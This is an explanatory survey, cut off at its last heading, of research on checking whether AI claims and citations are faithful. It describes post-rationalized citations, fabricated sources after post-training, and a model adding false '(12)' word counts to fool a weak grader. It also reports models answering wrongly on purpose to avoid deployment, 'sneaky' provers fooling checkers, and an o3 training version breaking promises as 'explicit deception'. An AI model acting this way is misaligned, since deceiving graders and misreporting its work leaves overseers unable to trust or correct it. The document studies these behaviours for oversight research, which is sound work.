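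The critic tries to describe a situation in which every check passes but the claim is false, as in the table, and one in which the claim is true but a check fails. For example, a check that required exactly 230,000 would wrongly reject a rounded figure if the agency's table showed 229,870. The compiler then repairs the list of checks, and the critic tries again, for up to four rounds. If a counterexample still works after the last round, the claim stays unverified.

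The most important list is the acceptance criteria for the finished work. The compiler writes them from the task and some information about the files as they were before the agent started. It doesn't see the agent's answer, log or finished files, so the agent can't replace "the figures match the agency's tables" with an easier goal, such as "the file exists and contains two numbers".

The program that combines the results never counts a crash or an unavailable check as a pass. A refutation needs conclusive evidence, and work supported only by the agent's own log stays unverified. The finished work can still pass if a step in the agent's reasoning is wrong, because the work is judged by its own criteria.

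Sun and colleagues tested Agent-as-a-Verifier on 89 computing tasks with five recorded attempts each. In 36 tasks, some attempts had succeeded and others had failed, so the choice of attempt mattered. Agent-as-a-Verifier picked a successful attempt in 30 of the 36. A verifier that used the same model to score each attempt did so in 24. More than three quarters of its scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so they barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones.

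The advantage may be smaller than six tasks. The scoring verifier's developers report a result equivalent to about 28 of the 36 with a different model and a finer scoring method. Ties may also have helped Agent-as-a-Verifier, because its verdicts have only five levels and a task counted as a success if any of the attempts tied for the top rank had passed.

The verifier can also send objections to an agent while it works. This raised GPT-5.6 Luna's results from 8 to 11 of 12 hard maths problems, from 63 to 73 of 87 computing tasks, and from 37 to 45 of the 50 programs with security flaws. But the work took about ten times as long, and the researchers didn't test what the agent could have done alone with the extra time.

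In one case the verifier found an error that the benchmark's tests had missed. The task was to write a fast program for finding eigenvectors, which are directions that a matrix stretches without turning. After trying 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one for which rounding errors made the program's answer wrong. The benchmark had checked correctness on only one random matrix of each size. The agent's own tests had also found a failure, but the agent submitted the program anyway. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, though it could equally be an ordinary bug that the agent left unfixed.

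### Separating the author of the claim from the author of the check

A model that misreads a question will probably misread it again when it writes the check. In the bakery example, it might test its program by confirming that 62 + 6 + 132 makes 200, which is true but doesn't show that it read the question correctly. If two models each misread one question in 20, independently of each other, both will misread the same question only one time in 400. If the first model also writes the check, its mistake could go unnoticed on nearly all the questions it misreads, or almost one in 20. This can happen even when the model has no incentive to choose an easy check, and such an incentive would make the problem worse.

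The better systems separate the two jobs by limiting the information each model gets. POPPER's designer gets the names of tables and columns but not the data, so it can't use the data to pick a test that is sure to succeed. Agent-as-a-Verifier hides the agent's answer from the model that writes the acceptance criteria.

Hiding information works only partly, since the verifier still made six wrong choices. In two tasks, it approved a failed attempt because the checks relied on files the agent had produced. In one, the agent had repaired a database, and the verifier compared the result with that same repaired database. In another two tasks, it rejected the only successful attempt because it read the instructions too literally. For instance, one agent had used a standard part of Python that the task didn't mention. In the last two, it couldn't run the checks that mattered.

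Sun and colleagues repeated some of the checks with the stronger GPT-5.6 Terra. It corrected several of Luna's errors but approved the same repaired database and rejected the same use of Python. Separate models can make the same mistakes, so the true figure for two models would be between one in 400 and one in 20.

In the check-label proposal, the answering model writes its own checks, an arrangement these systems are designed to avoid. A developer could keep those labels and have a second model write another check from the question and the claim alone. Both models would probably name the agency's table for the ridership figure, but each would have to choose its own comparison cities for the causal claim. If one set of cities supported the claim and the other refuted it, the overseer would learn that the verdict depends on the choice of cities, which a single label would not have shown.

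## Tests of whether a label shows what the model relied on

A second model can write another check for a claim, but that won't show why the first model made the claim. If the first model produced the ridership figure from memory and then found a matching table to cite, the table supports the figure, but the citation isn't faithful because the model didn't rely on the table. The answer would read the same if the figure had come from the table.

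*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions for a faithful citation: the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In the paper's example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One of its documents contains that fact, and another mentions only Berlin's nightlife. Post-rationalization, in which the model cites a document to fit an answer it already had, becomes visible only if the model picks the nightlife page by mistake.

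To find out whether a document had a causal effect, researchers change the documents and run the model again.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model would cite a passage just because it contained the right words.

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved documents and cites a document for each statement.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a document that the model didn't cite for it.
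3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. The researchers see whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions with answers in Wikipedia. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the model had retrieved it but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases, about two thirds of the total, where the original phrase reappeared in the new answer.

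### Subtracting the citations that would have happened anyway

The test had no control, so it didn't show how many of these citations the planted words caused. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with one. They ran the model with and without the planted words and subtracted:

attributable rate = citation rate with the words − citation rate without them.

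Khan and Bhuyan's base model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is far smaller than Command R+. The model had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Khan and Bhuyan planted the four consecutive words with the most letters from each cited sentence.

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

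In the main version of the test, the words go into a passage that the model retrieved but didn't cite. The control rate is then zero by design. Without the planted words, the model gets its original input and produces its original answer, which didn't cite that passage for that claim. On Natural Questions, 52 of 371 claims followed the planted words, so the attributable rate is

52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0 percentage points.

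The control matters much more when the words go into a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. There were 69 such claims on Natural Questions. With the words planted, the model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer for 58 of them, or 84%, which looks terrible. But without the words it cited the passage for all 69, because Khan and Bhuyan had picked passages it already cited. The attributable rate is

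58/69 − 69/69 = −15.9 percentage points.

Changing the input changed some of the answers, and 11 of them lost a citation they'd had before, so the negative figure doesn't mean that planting made the citations more faithful. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the claim itself, the result was 9 of 69 against 0 of 69, a difference of 13.0 percentage points, which is close to the main result.

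The lack of a control probably doesn't explain Wallat and colleagues' 57%, since the model hadn't cited those documents before. But leaving out answers where the phrase didn't reappear inflates that figure. If none of those answers cited the altered document, the rate across all cases would be between 36% and 40%. That is still more than twice 14%, and the rest of the gap may come from the different model and citation format. Command R+ first wrote an answer without citations and then one with them, which may encourage it to attach sources afterwards.

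A more basic problem is that the results of both experiments have other possible explanations. The instructions told Qwen to answer only from the passages, and after planting, the altered passage does contain some of the claim's words. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing it could count as following the instructions, and they didn't check by hand how often that explanation fits. The model could also have read the article about Ledger both times and gotten only the citation wrong. The test shows that matching words can attract a citation, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

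### What training for correct answers did

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Other researchers had trained these from the same Qwen model using reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended mainly on whether the final answer was right. Because all four models started from the same weights, any difference between them comes from the later training. The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test, in percentage points.

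| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Training for correct answers didn't detectably improve faithfulness in any of the 12 comparisons with the base model. The only statistically significant change was on RAGTruth, where R-Search's unfaithfulness rate was 3.0 points higher. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, enough to halve the rate on Natural Questions, so a smaller improvement could have gone undetected.

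The result isn't surprising, because the agents weren't penalized for citing the wrong passage. Even the citation rewards that other developers have used are based on whether a source supports a claim, so a post-rationalized citation can earn them.

These are small models from one family, and current systems may behave differently. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, which made the comparison fair but was unfamiliar to the agents, which had learned to search for themselves over several steps. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model, and the questions it skipped might have had different rates.

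Khan and Bhuyan suggest building the planting test into training and penalizing a model whenever its citation follows the planted words. They always plant the words at the end of a passage, so a model trained this way might learn to ignore the last few words of each passage. Varying the position of the planted words would make that harder.

### Changing a fact in the sources

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, test more directly whether an answer came from memory. In the bus example, they would change the date of the fare cut from 2024 to 1994 in every retrieved page and ask again. The model relied on the pages if it answers "1994" and on memory if it answers "2024".

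Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest (14 billion parameters). A Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered from memory 15.7% of the time. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, about the same as for answers from the pages.

The rates depend on how wrong the new date is. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years. Rejecting a date that is wrong by two centuries seems sensible, and a model might do so after reading the page carefully. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave both the date on the page and the one it remembered, and said the source looked wrong. An overseer would probably find that more useful than either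 date alone.

Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic support checkers, small models that judge whether a passage backs a claim. The checkers did no better than chance at identifying answers that came from memory. The researchers had removed the original date from every page, so no page supported an answer from memory. A checker that compared the dates would have caught the error, and so would an overseer who opened the page. The researchers call this a structural problem because a model answering from memory will choose a page that supports its answer, which fairly describes ordinary use but not this experiment.

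A model can also have learned a fact without relying on it when it answers. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original values without any pages, but it followed the altered pages for 191 of them. This made post-rationalization hard to detect from the model's own probabilities. The best detector measured how much the pages changed the model's confidence in a value, and at least 55% of its flags were wrong.

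Removing a document is a weaker test than changing it, because the model may find the same fact elsewhere. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes an answer that cited exactly the two documents it should have, out of ten. Removing one of the two had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. Correct citations can therefore poorly reflect which documents affect the output, though one case doesn't show how often this happens.

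### Experiments on stated reasoning

Researchers have run similar tests on a model's stated reasoning, often called its chain of thought.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence that a model's chain of thought can leave out what decided its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the same option, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

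In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's written reasoning. In one problem, 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed 24% to 20% partway through the reasoning. The model then calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. In this case, the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

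Researchers also cut the reasoning short to see whether the model would still give the same answer. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning, perhaps because they could do more of the work without it.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put a suggested answer in the prompt and looked at whether the reasoning mentioned it. As Barez and colleagues report, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for more faithful reasoning, explains how it calculates a score of this kind, using wrong hints on questions that the model had answered correctly:

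acknowledgment rate = (answers that switch to the hint and acknowledge it) ÷ (all answers that switch to the hint).

If the model switched 40 answers and acknowledged the hint in 10 of them, the acknowledgment rate would be 25%. Barez and colleagues note other researchers' warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The rate also varies greatly with the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

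Newer models can still follow a simple hint without acknowledging it. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested eleven models on difficult science questions that each model could answer correctly at least half the time. The simple hint was a wrong answer in a block of data about the question. The researchers measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, then subtracted how often it chose that wrong answer with no hint. The difference was 38 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 3 for two of the open models.

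They also used hints that the model had to decode. For example, a hint might give the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C. Hidden use of these harder hints fell to near zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of them, but almost always openly. This is probably because a model that has to work something out in writing leaves a trace. In the bus answer, a model might recall 230,000 in one step without showing where it came from, but a calculation of the cost per trip would be more likely to appear in its reasoning.

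Answers that count as concealment can still contain signs that might make a careful reader suspicious. Dhoot and colleagues followed one open model, OLMo-3, through its training. In the finished version, 76% of the answers that their automatic judge classed as concealing the hint still mentioned the planted data somewhere.

Forecasts may be a harder case, because many documents can each move the forecast slightly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) removed news articles one at a time from a small forecasting model's prompts. In 460 cases, this moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning didn't measurably change. Some of the shifts were probably due to chance, since each forecast averaged only three samples. When the researchers added a misleading article instead, the model adopted it openly on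 81% of questions and silently on 2.5%.

A larger version of the model gave the same answer with and without written reasoning on 67% of the test questions. The model may therefore have mostly settled on a forecast like "boardings will average more than 240,000 in late 2027" before it writes its reasons.

### Whether a check label needs to be faithful

A refuting check can be useful even if the model never used it, because a failed check counts against the claim however the model arrived at the claim. The model couldn't have used some checks. The agency's figure for late 2027 doesn't exist yet, and the comparison with other cities may never have been run. If labels could name only what the model relied on, they would have to leave out both checks.

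A check that the model didn't use may be better evidence than one it did. If the model copied 230,000 from the table, an overseer who finds 230,000 there learns only that the model copied correctly. But if the model remembered the figure from a news report based on the city's own passenger survey, the table is a second, partly independent source.

Abbas and colleagues argue the opposite, that a page can't confirm a claim it didn't produce. This seems too strong, because the table is equally good evidence about ridership whether or not the claim came from it. Their argument would be stronger if the model had looked through ten pages, found that seven disagreed with its figure and cited one of the three that agreed. The match would then be weak evidence, because the model had chosen the page for agreeing. The label would have to mention the other seven pages to fix this. Being faithful wouldn't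 be enough, since the model could have got its figure from one of the three that agreed.

The case for faithfulness is stronger when the overseer wants to know why the model made the claim. Suppose a councillor writes "I'm proud of our fare cut, did it work?", and the model credits the cut with most of the rise in ridership because it tends to agree with the user. The label names a comparison with other cities, which is a good check but takes weeks, so the councillor may assume that the model based its claim on evidence like this. Checking the ridership figure wouldn't reveal the flattery, because that figure is correct. If she knew about the flattery, she could ask again in neutral words, and would have reason to doubt the model's other favourable claims.

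The stated reasons matter most for value judgements, where the label is "none". If the model writes that the policy was worth its cost because poorer households saved money, but it was following the councillor's opinion, checking the ridership data won't reveal the mismatch.

A label could avoid some of this confusion by separating how to check a claim from where the claim came from. "To check this, see the agency's table" gives a way to check a number without stating its origin. "Source: the agency's table" does state the origin, and that statement needs its own refuting check, which could be a change to the prompt.

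Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations this way. In 26 of 30 responses, Google's model Gemma said that a short program returned random numbers from 2 to 9, when the range was 2 to 11. One explanation was that the names "max" and "min" in the code had misled it. If so, neutral names should prevent the mistake, and when the researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", Gemma made it in only 1 of 30 responses. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such changes, cost them about $1 to $2. For the bus claim, someone could delete "I'm proud of our fare cut" from the question and see whether the model still credits the cut with most of the rise.

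They also trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would alter their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in the training data. Training them to write open-ended explanations worked less well. Some explanations confidently described effects that didn't occur, which misled a stronger model that used them to predict behaviour. In a separate test with two small models, a model trained on data about the other predicted its behaviour as well as the other model did. A developer could therefore have a separate model suggest what influenced an answer, then test the suggestion by changing the prompt.

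## Experiments on whether training pressure moves deception into the labels

Changing a prompt can show what influenced one answer, but not what habits a model will pick up in training. A model rewarded for well-labelled claims might learn to find good checks, but it might also learn to write labels that make weak claims look solid. In the bus example, such labels could take at least four forms.

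| How the label misleads | Example | What happens if the overseer runs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The check is too weak to fail | "Boardings rose from 200,000 to 230,000. Check: does the agency's annual report mention growth?" | It passes, even if boardings rose by only 2,000 |
| A fact is marked as opinion | "The fare cut is what won riders back. Check: none (value judgement)" | There is nothing to run |
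| The source doesn't exist | "The fare cut caused most of the rise. Check: the 2025 Regional Fare Study" | The overseer can't find the study |
| The claims are true but chosen to mislead | Accurate labels on the rise in ridership, in an answer that leaves out the $30 million cost | Every check passes |

Running the named check exposes the invented source but not the causal claim disguised as an opinion. That disguise can even raise the score if the citation reward exempts opinions from needing a source.

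A model can write any of these labels without intending to deceive. It may name a weak check because it can't think of a better one, and most of the experiments below measure what models write without showing why. There is no model trained on check labels to study, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

### True facts arranged to mislead

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) tested whether models slant true information when an institution wants a particular outcome. They wrote 160 scenarios in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. In each one, somebody faces a decision, and the model receives three facts in favour of an option and three against it, in random order. The model summarises the facts twice, once with instructions to be neutral and once with a role and a goal, such as a health-plan enrolment specialist whose programme wants more families to sign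 up. It is never instructed to mislead anyone.

When given a goal, the 12 models changed the order and wording of facts but rarely left any out. They included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% in the neutral summaries. The chance that a favourable fact came before an unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. A judge model scored the wording of each fact as 1 if it favoured the goal, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it worked against the goal. The average score rose by 0.2, equivalent to one mention in five moving from neutral to favourable. All 12 models shifted their wording towards the goal.

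In one scenario, a family comparing insurance plans is considering one with an annual out-of-pocket limit of $8,900. The neutral summary describes this limit as high, while the sales-minded summary describes it as "just $8,900" and presents the lack of cover outside the plan's network as an "emergency safety net". The sales-minded summary adds that this restriction keeps premiums low, which none of the six facts supports.

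Check labels would help with part of this summary. The claim about premiums, for which the model had no evidence, would need its own check. But the label on "just $8,900" would point to the plan document, which would confirm the number and leave the word "just" unchecked.

Two annotators compared the summaries without knowing which instructions had produced them. They picked the goal-driven summary as more favourable than the evidence warranted in 28 of 50 judgements for the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores, and in 7 of 50 for the 25 pairs with the lowest. The scores therefore seem to reflect something readers notice, at least when they have a list of all six facts, which a councillor reading about the fare cut would not have.

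Larger models and models that reason before answering weren't consistently more neutral. The slant almost disappeared in the legal scenarios. Giannouris and colleagues also gave two small models a short instruction to avoid softening or amplifying any fact, which cut the shift in wording by more than 60%. The experiment shows that a model can mislead even when every factual label in its answer would pass. It doesn't show that training causes the slant, because the slant came from a goal in the prompt.

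### What happens when people ask for sources

Comparing models before and after training is a closer test of its effects. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, did this for invented sources. Naboulsi suspected that training rewards answers that look well supported, and that a fake citation looks as good as a real one to a grader that doesn't check. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, making the predictions and analysis plan public before testing any model.

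The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third ask about well-known works, and another third ask about real but obscure ones with 2 to 49 citations. The rest have no correct source, because Naboulsi made up their subjects and searched several databases to make sure that nothing similar existed.

The first 12 models came from three open model families, each saved at four stages of training. Each family starts with a base model, which has only had pre-training. The later versions add supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between answers, then in most cases reinforcement learning. The models had no search tool, so they could cite only from memory.

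Each model answered every question under four prompts. The first just asked the question, and the second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third told the model that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation. The fourth asked for a long answer without mentioning sources. This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. Software looked up the citations in databases, and an AI judge with web search examined those the software couldn't confirm. An answer counted as containing a fabrication if at least one of its citations was fake.

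Naboulsi later added three more models and repeated the analysis. The table gives the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation.

| Models | Plain question | Asked for citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models (3 of the first 12) | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models (9 of the first 12) | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| Base models (4 of all 15) | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
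| Post-trained models (11 of all 15) | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The main result is the gap between the two changes, which statisticians call an interaction. For the first 12 models it is

39.5 − (−8.3) = 47.8 percentage points,

and for all 15 it is 41.5 points (calculated before rounding). It appears in all three subject areas. Length doesn't explain it, because asking the first set of post-trained models for citations produced fabrications 28 points more often than asking them for a long answer.

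The base models are poor examples of honesty, because a model that doesn't cite sources when asked can't fabricate any. One of them cited a source in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its post-trained version. The base model that Naboulsi added later did cite heavily when asked, and its fabrication rate rose from 48% to 72%, much like a post-trained model's. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The rise in the post-trained models' fabrication rates is therefore the firmer finding, and it barely changed when the new models were added.

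Part of that rise also occurs because answers with more citations have more chances to include a fake one. If each citation independently had a 40% chance of being fake, an answer with two citations would contain at least one fake 64% of the time. When Naboulsi adjusted for the number of citations, the interaction became much smaller but didn't disappear.

### The prediction that failed

A model that hasn't memorised an obscure paper is about as unable to cite it as a paper that doesn't exist. If models invent sources only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly when asked about either kind of paper. Naboulsi predicted that rewards during training would instead raise fabrication most on obscure works, where the incentive to fabricate is strongest.

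The estimated rate on the obscure works rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones, but it rose about as steeply on the well-known works. With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the size Naboulsi had registered, so the first null result was weak evidence. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

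The timing also suggests that reward alone doesn't explain the rise. Most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning, which uses no grader. After that stage, the odds of a fabrication were about 10 times those of the base model. They rose to 17 times after preference training and stayed there. Fine-tuning could still pass on the effects of reward if the examples came from models trained to score well with a grader, but the study can't test that.

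Naboulsi also built a stand-in for a careless grader, which used only surface features such as the number of citations and whether author names seemed plausible. It preferred the finished model's answer to the base model's 86% of the time. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the preference fell to 52%, and almost all of those pairs were ties. A grader like this rewards more citations, and plausible details add almost nothing to the score. The graders that developers used on these models may have behaved differently.

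Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven" the cause of the invented citations. The main rival explanation is that post-trained models follow instructions, so a model told to "give two citations" will sometimes invent them if it can't look anything up. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact rates. The original plan accepted any citation that the databases had matched, but a hand check found that only 12 of 20 such matches were right. Naboulsi had the AI judge re-examine 6,852 of them, and without that correction the interaction is 33.5 points instead of 47.8. The judge also became more likely to call citations fake partway through the study. Naboulsi, who was the only person to label a sample by hand, agreed with 78% of the judge's fabrication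 verdicts in that sample. The models are also fairly small by current standards, and none is a leading commercial system.

For check labels, the cause matters less than the trigger. A scheme that demands a refuting check for every claim asks for sources in every sentence, so an obedient model and a reward-hacking one might both fill the slot with something invented. Permission to leave it empty probably helps. When the prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, 32% of answers contained a citation, compared with 68% for the plain question. (That figure doesn't show whether the missing citations were mostly the fake ones.)

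The experiment also suggests that fake citations may be detectable from a model's internal activity. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the activity of one small model as it wrote its citations. Given one real and one fake citation from questions it hadn't seen, the classifier would pick out the fake about 89% of the time. A classifier trained on true and false statements in general did no better than chance on citations. A developer would therefore need examples of fake check labels to build such a detector, and even a good detector wouldn't prove that the model knows a source is fake.

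### False word counts and honest reports

In a training experiment at OpenAI, a model learned to write false labels, though no one had asked it for labels. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the model had to write sentences of set lengths, for instance 12 words, then 18, then 12 again. The grader was a weak model that counted badly. During training, the model began to put the required number in brackets after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. In a translated example, an 11-word sentence ends with "(12)".

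The number in brackets is much like a check label, because it is a claim about the sentence that anyone can refute by counting. The grader accepted the number instead of counting. As training went on, the grader became worse at detecting answers that broke the rule.

In a second stage of the same experiment, the model followed each answer with a report, which OpenAI calls a confession, listing what the answer should have done and whether it had done it. A separate reward depended only on the honesty of this report, and admitting a failure didn't reduce the reward for the answer. Although the same weak grader scored the reports, they became more accurate during training, and by the end nearly all of them were right about the word counts. In the translated example, the model admits in its report that it added the numbers without meeting the requirement.

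Barak and colleagues explain this with an argument about which route to reward is easiest. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time, while a trick fools them 50% of the time. Training will then favour the trick. In the report, the model can again try to fool the grader, by denying the trick, and suppose this also works 50% of the time. The honest alternative is now much easier than it was in the task, because the model only has to point to the trick. If the grader confirms honest reports more than 50% of the time, honesty earns more. In symbols, honesty pays when

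h > d,

where h is the chance that the grader accepts an honest report and d is the chance that it accepts a dishonest one.

The grader can be weak because an admission identifies what to check. Confirming that the first sentence has 11 words, for example, is much easier than finding every fault in a long answer. The grader also doesn't need a correct answer for comparison, so a developer can add these reports to ordinary training tasks.

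OpenAI did not repeat the word-count training without the reward for honest reports, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward. In other tests, where the model had misbehaved, one of the main changes after training was that it more often admitted the failure outright in its reports instead of saying it was unsure. That is useful, but it could come from more careful checking as much as from greater honesty.

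### When honesty stops being the easier route

Reports fail more often when the model is confused than when it has deliberately broken a rule. A model that miscounts its sentence as 12 words will report 12. A model that wrongly believes the agency publishes weekday averages will name a table that doesn't contain them. Rewarding honesty won't correct this kind of error unless someone checks the table.

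The report's fixed form also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In one test, they told models that scoring above 50% would prevent deployment, and some models then gave wrong answers on purpose. In borderline cases, the models admitted in their reports that the answers were wrong but didn't explicitly give the reason. A check label is even narrower. It has a space for the source of a ridership figure, but none for disclosing that the model left out a policy's cost because the user seemed proud of the policy.

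The condition h > d also depends on the claim. For the ridership figure, the grader can look at the agency's table, so an honest label nearly always passes and an invented one nearly always fails. For the causal claim, an honest model might write "no check known", which gives the grader nothing to confirm. Suppose the grader accepts that label 40% of the time, because it can look lazy, and accepts an impressive but useless comparison of cities 50% of the time. The useless comparison then earns more reward on average than the honest label, even though the reward is meant only for honesty.

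The false word counts also differed from the report in where they appeared. They were part of the answer and earned reward by making it look better, while the report came after the answer and could earn reward by making it look worse. Check labels are part of the answer, so unless the developer scores them separately, the pressure on them will resemble the pressure on word counts like "(12)".

### Training a model against its checker

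Earlier work trained the checker along with the model. In their 2024 prover-verifier games, Kirchner and colleagues set an honest and a "sneaky" version of a maths model against a small checker. They wanted *completeness*, meaning that the checker accepts the honest model's correct solutions, and *soundness*, meaning that it rejects every wrong solution, regardless of its source.

Training went in rounds. In each round, the checker first learned to separate right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds. Then both versions of the model trained against the new checker until the sneaky one produced solutions that fooled it, and those solutions became training examples for the next checker.

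The sneaky version needed more and more training to fool the checker. Its early solutions had several obvious mistakes, while the later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as turning a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. Larger checkers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the sneaky models trained to fool a checker a hundredth the size of the model succeeded within the 8,000 training steps allowed. A checker a thousandth the size stayed vulnerable for several more rounds. But a checker as large as the model didn't improve from round to round, possibly because the sneaky version could predict its mistakes too easily.

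The researchers also tried rewarding the model only for convincing the checker, not for being right. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct. Over several rounds, the checkers usually became harder to fool, but people did not become noticeably better at judging the solutions. The human test was a pilot with design flaws. A grader that scores how good a check label looks would create the same kind of pressure.

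All of this worked because the researchers had the correct answer to every problem. They expect the method to be less useful where correct answers are hard or impossible to collect, as they are for most causal claims and every unresolved forecast. They also studied only school maths.

Later work has mostly developed the theory or tried to remove the legibility tax. Kim and Lee suggest that the older method may have lost accuracy partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its proof. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) surveys the field and distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. The first limits a checker's average error rate over some collection of tasks, while the second holds against every possible strategy for fooling the checker. *Self-Proving Models* (2025) gets the second kind from a fixed, hand-written checking procedure that questions the model about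 each answer.

The difference between performing well on average and having a guarantee against every strategy matters for check labels because a model keeps changing its strategy during training. A grader that catches most of today's bad labels may do worse later, as the word-count grader did while the model learned. Guarantees against every strategy exist for problems with exact rules, but nobody has one for a check like "compare with similar cities".

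### Models that learn what the grader wants

A more general worry is that training teaches a model to care about the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) reports evidence of this from OpenAI's model o3. The researchers used versions saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

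A model that aims to help and a model that aims for a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpful behaviour. Telling a model what the grader prefers doesn't separate them, because capable models often recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

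Both copies then received a coding task that was hard to finish without a certain tool, and they had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

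In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late version writes that the leadership treats broken promises as failures. It then writes that this task probably has an ordinary grader that runs tests, calls its plan "explicit deception" and goes ahead with it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. Training made little difference when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. The run left out safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 behaves.

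The 9% figure is somewhat encouraging, because the late version kept its promise far more often than the early one when it believed that honesty would score well. A convincing reward for honest labels might therefore work on such a model, but its honesty would depend on its guess about the grader. It might name a good check for the ridership figure, which it expects a grader to look up, and a useless one for the causal claim. Once deployed, it might guess that no grader is reading and that the councillor won't open the table.

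### How large a penalty would have to be

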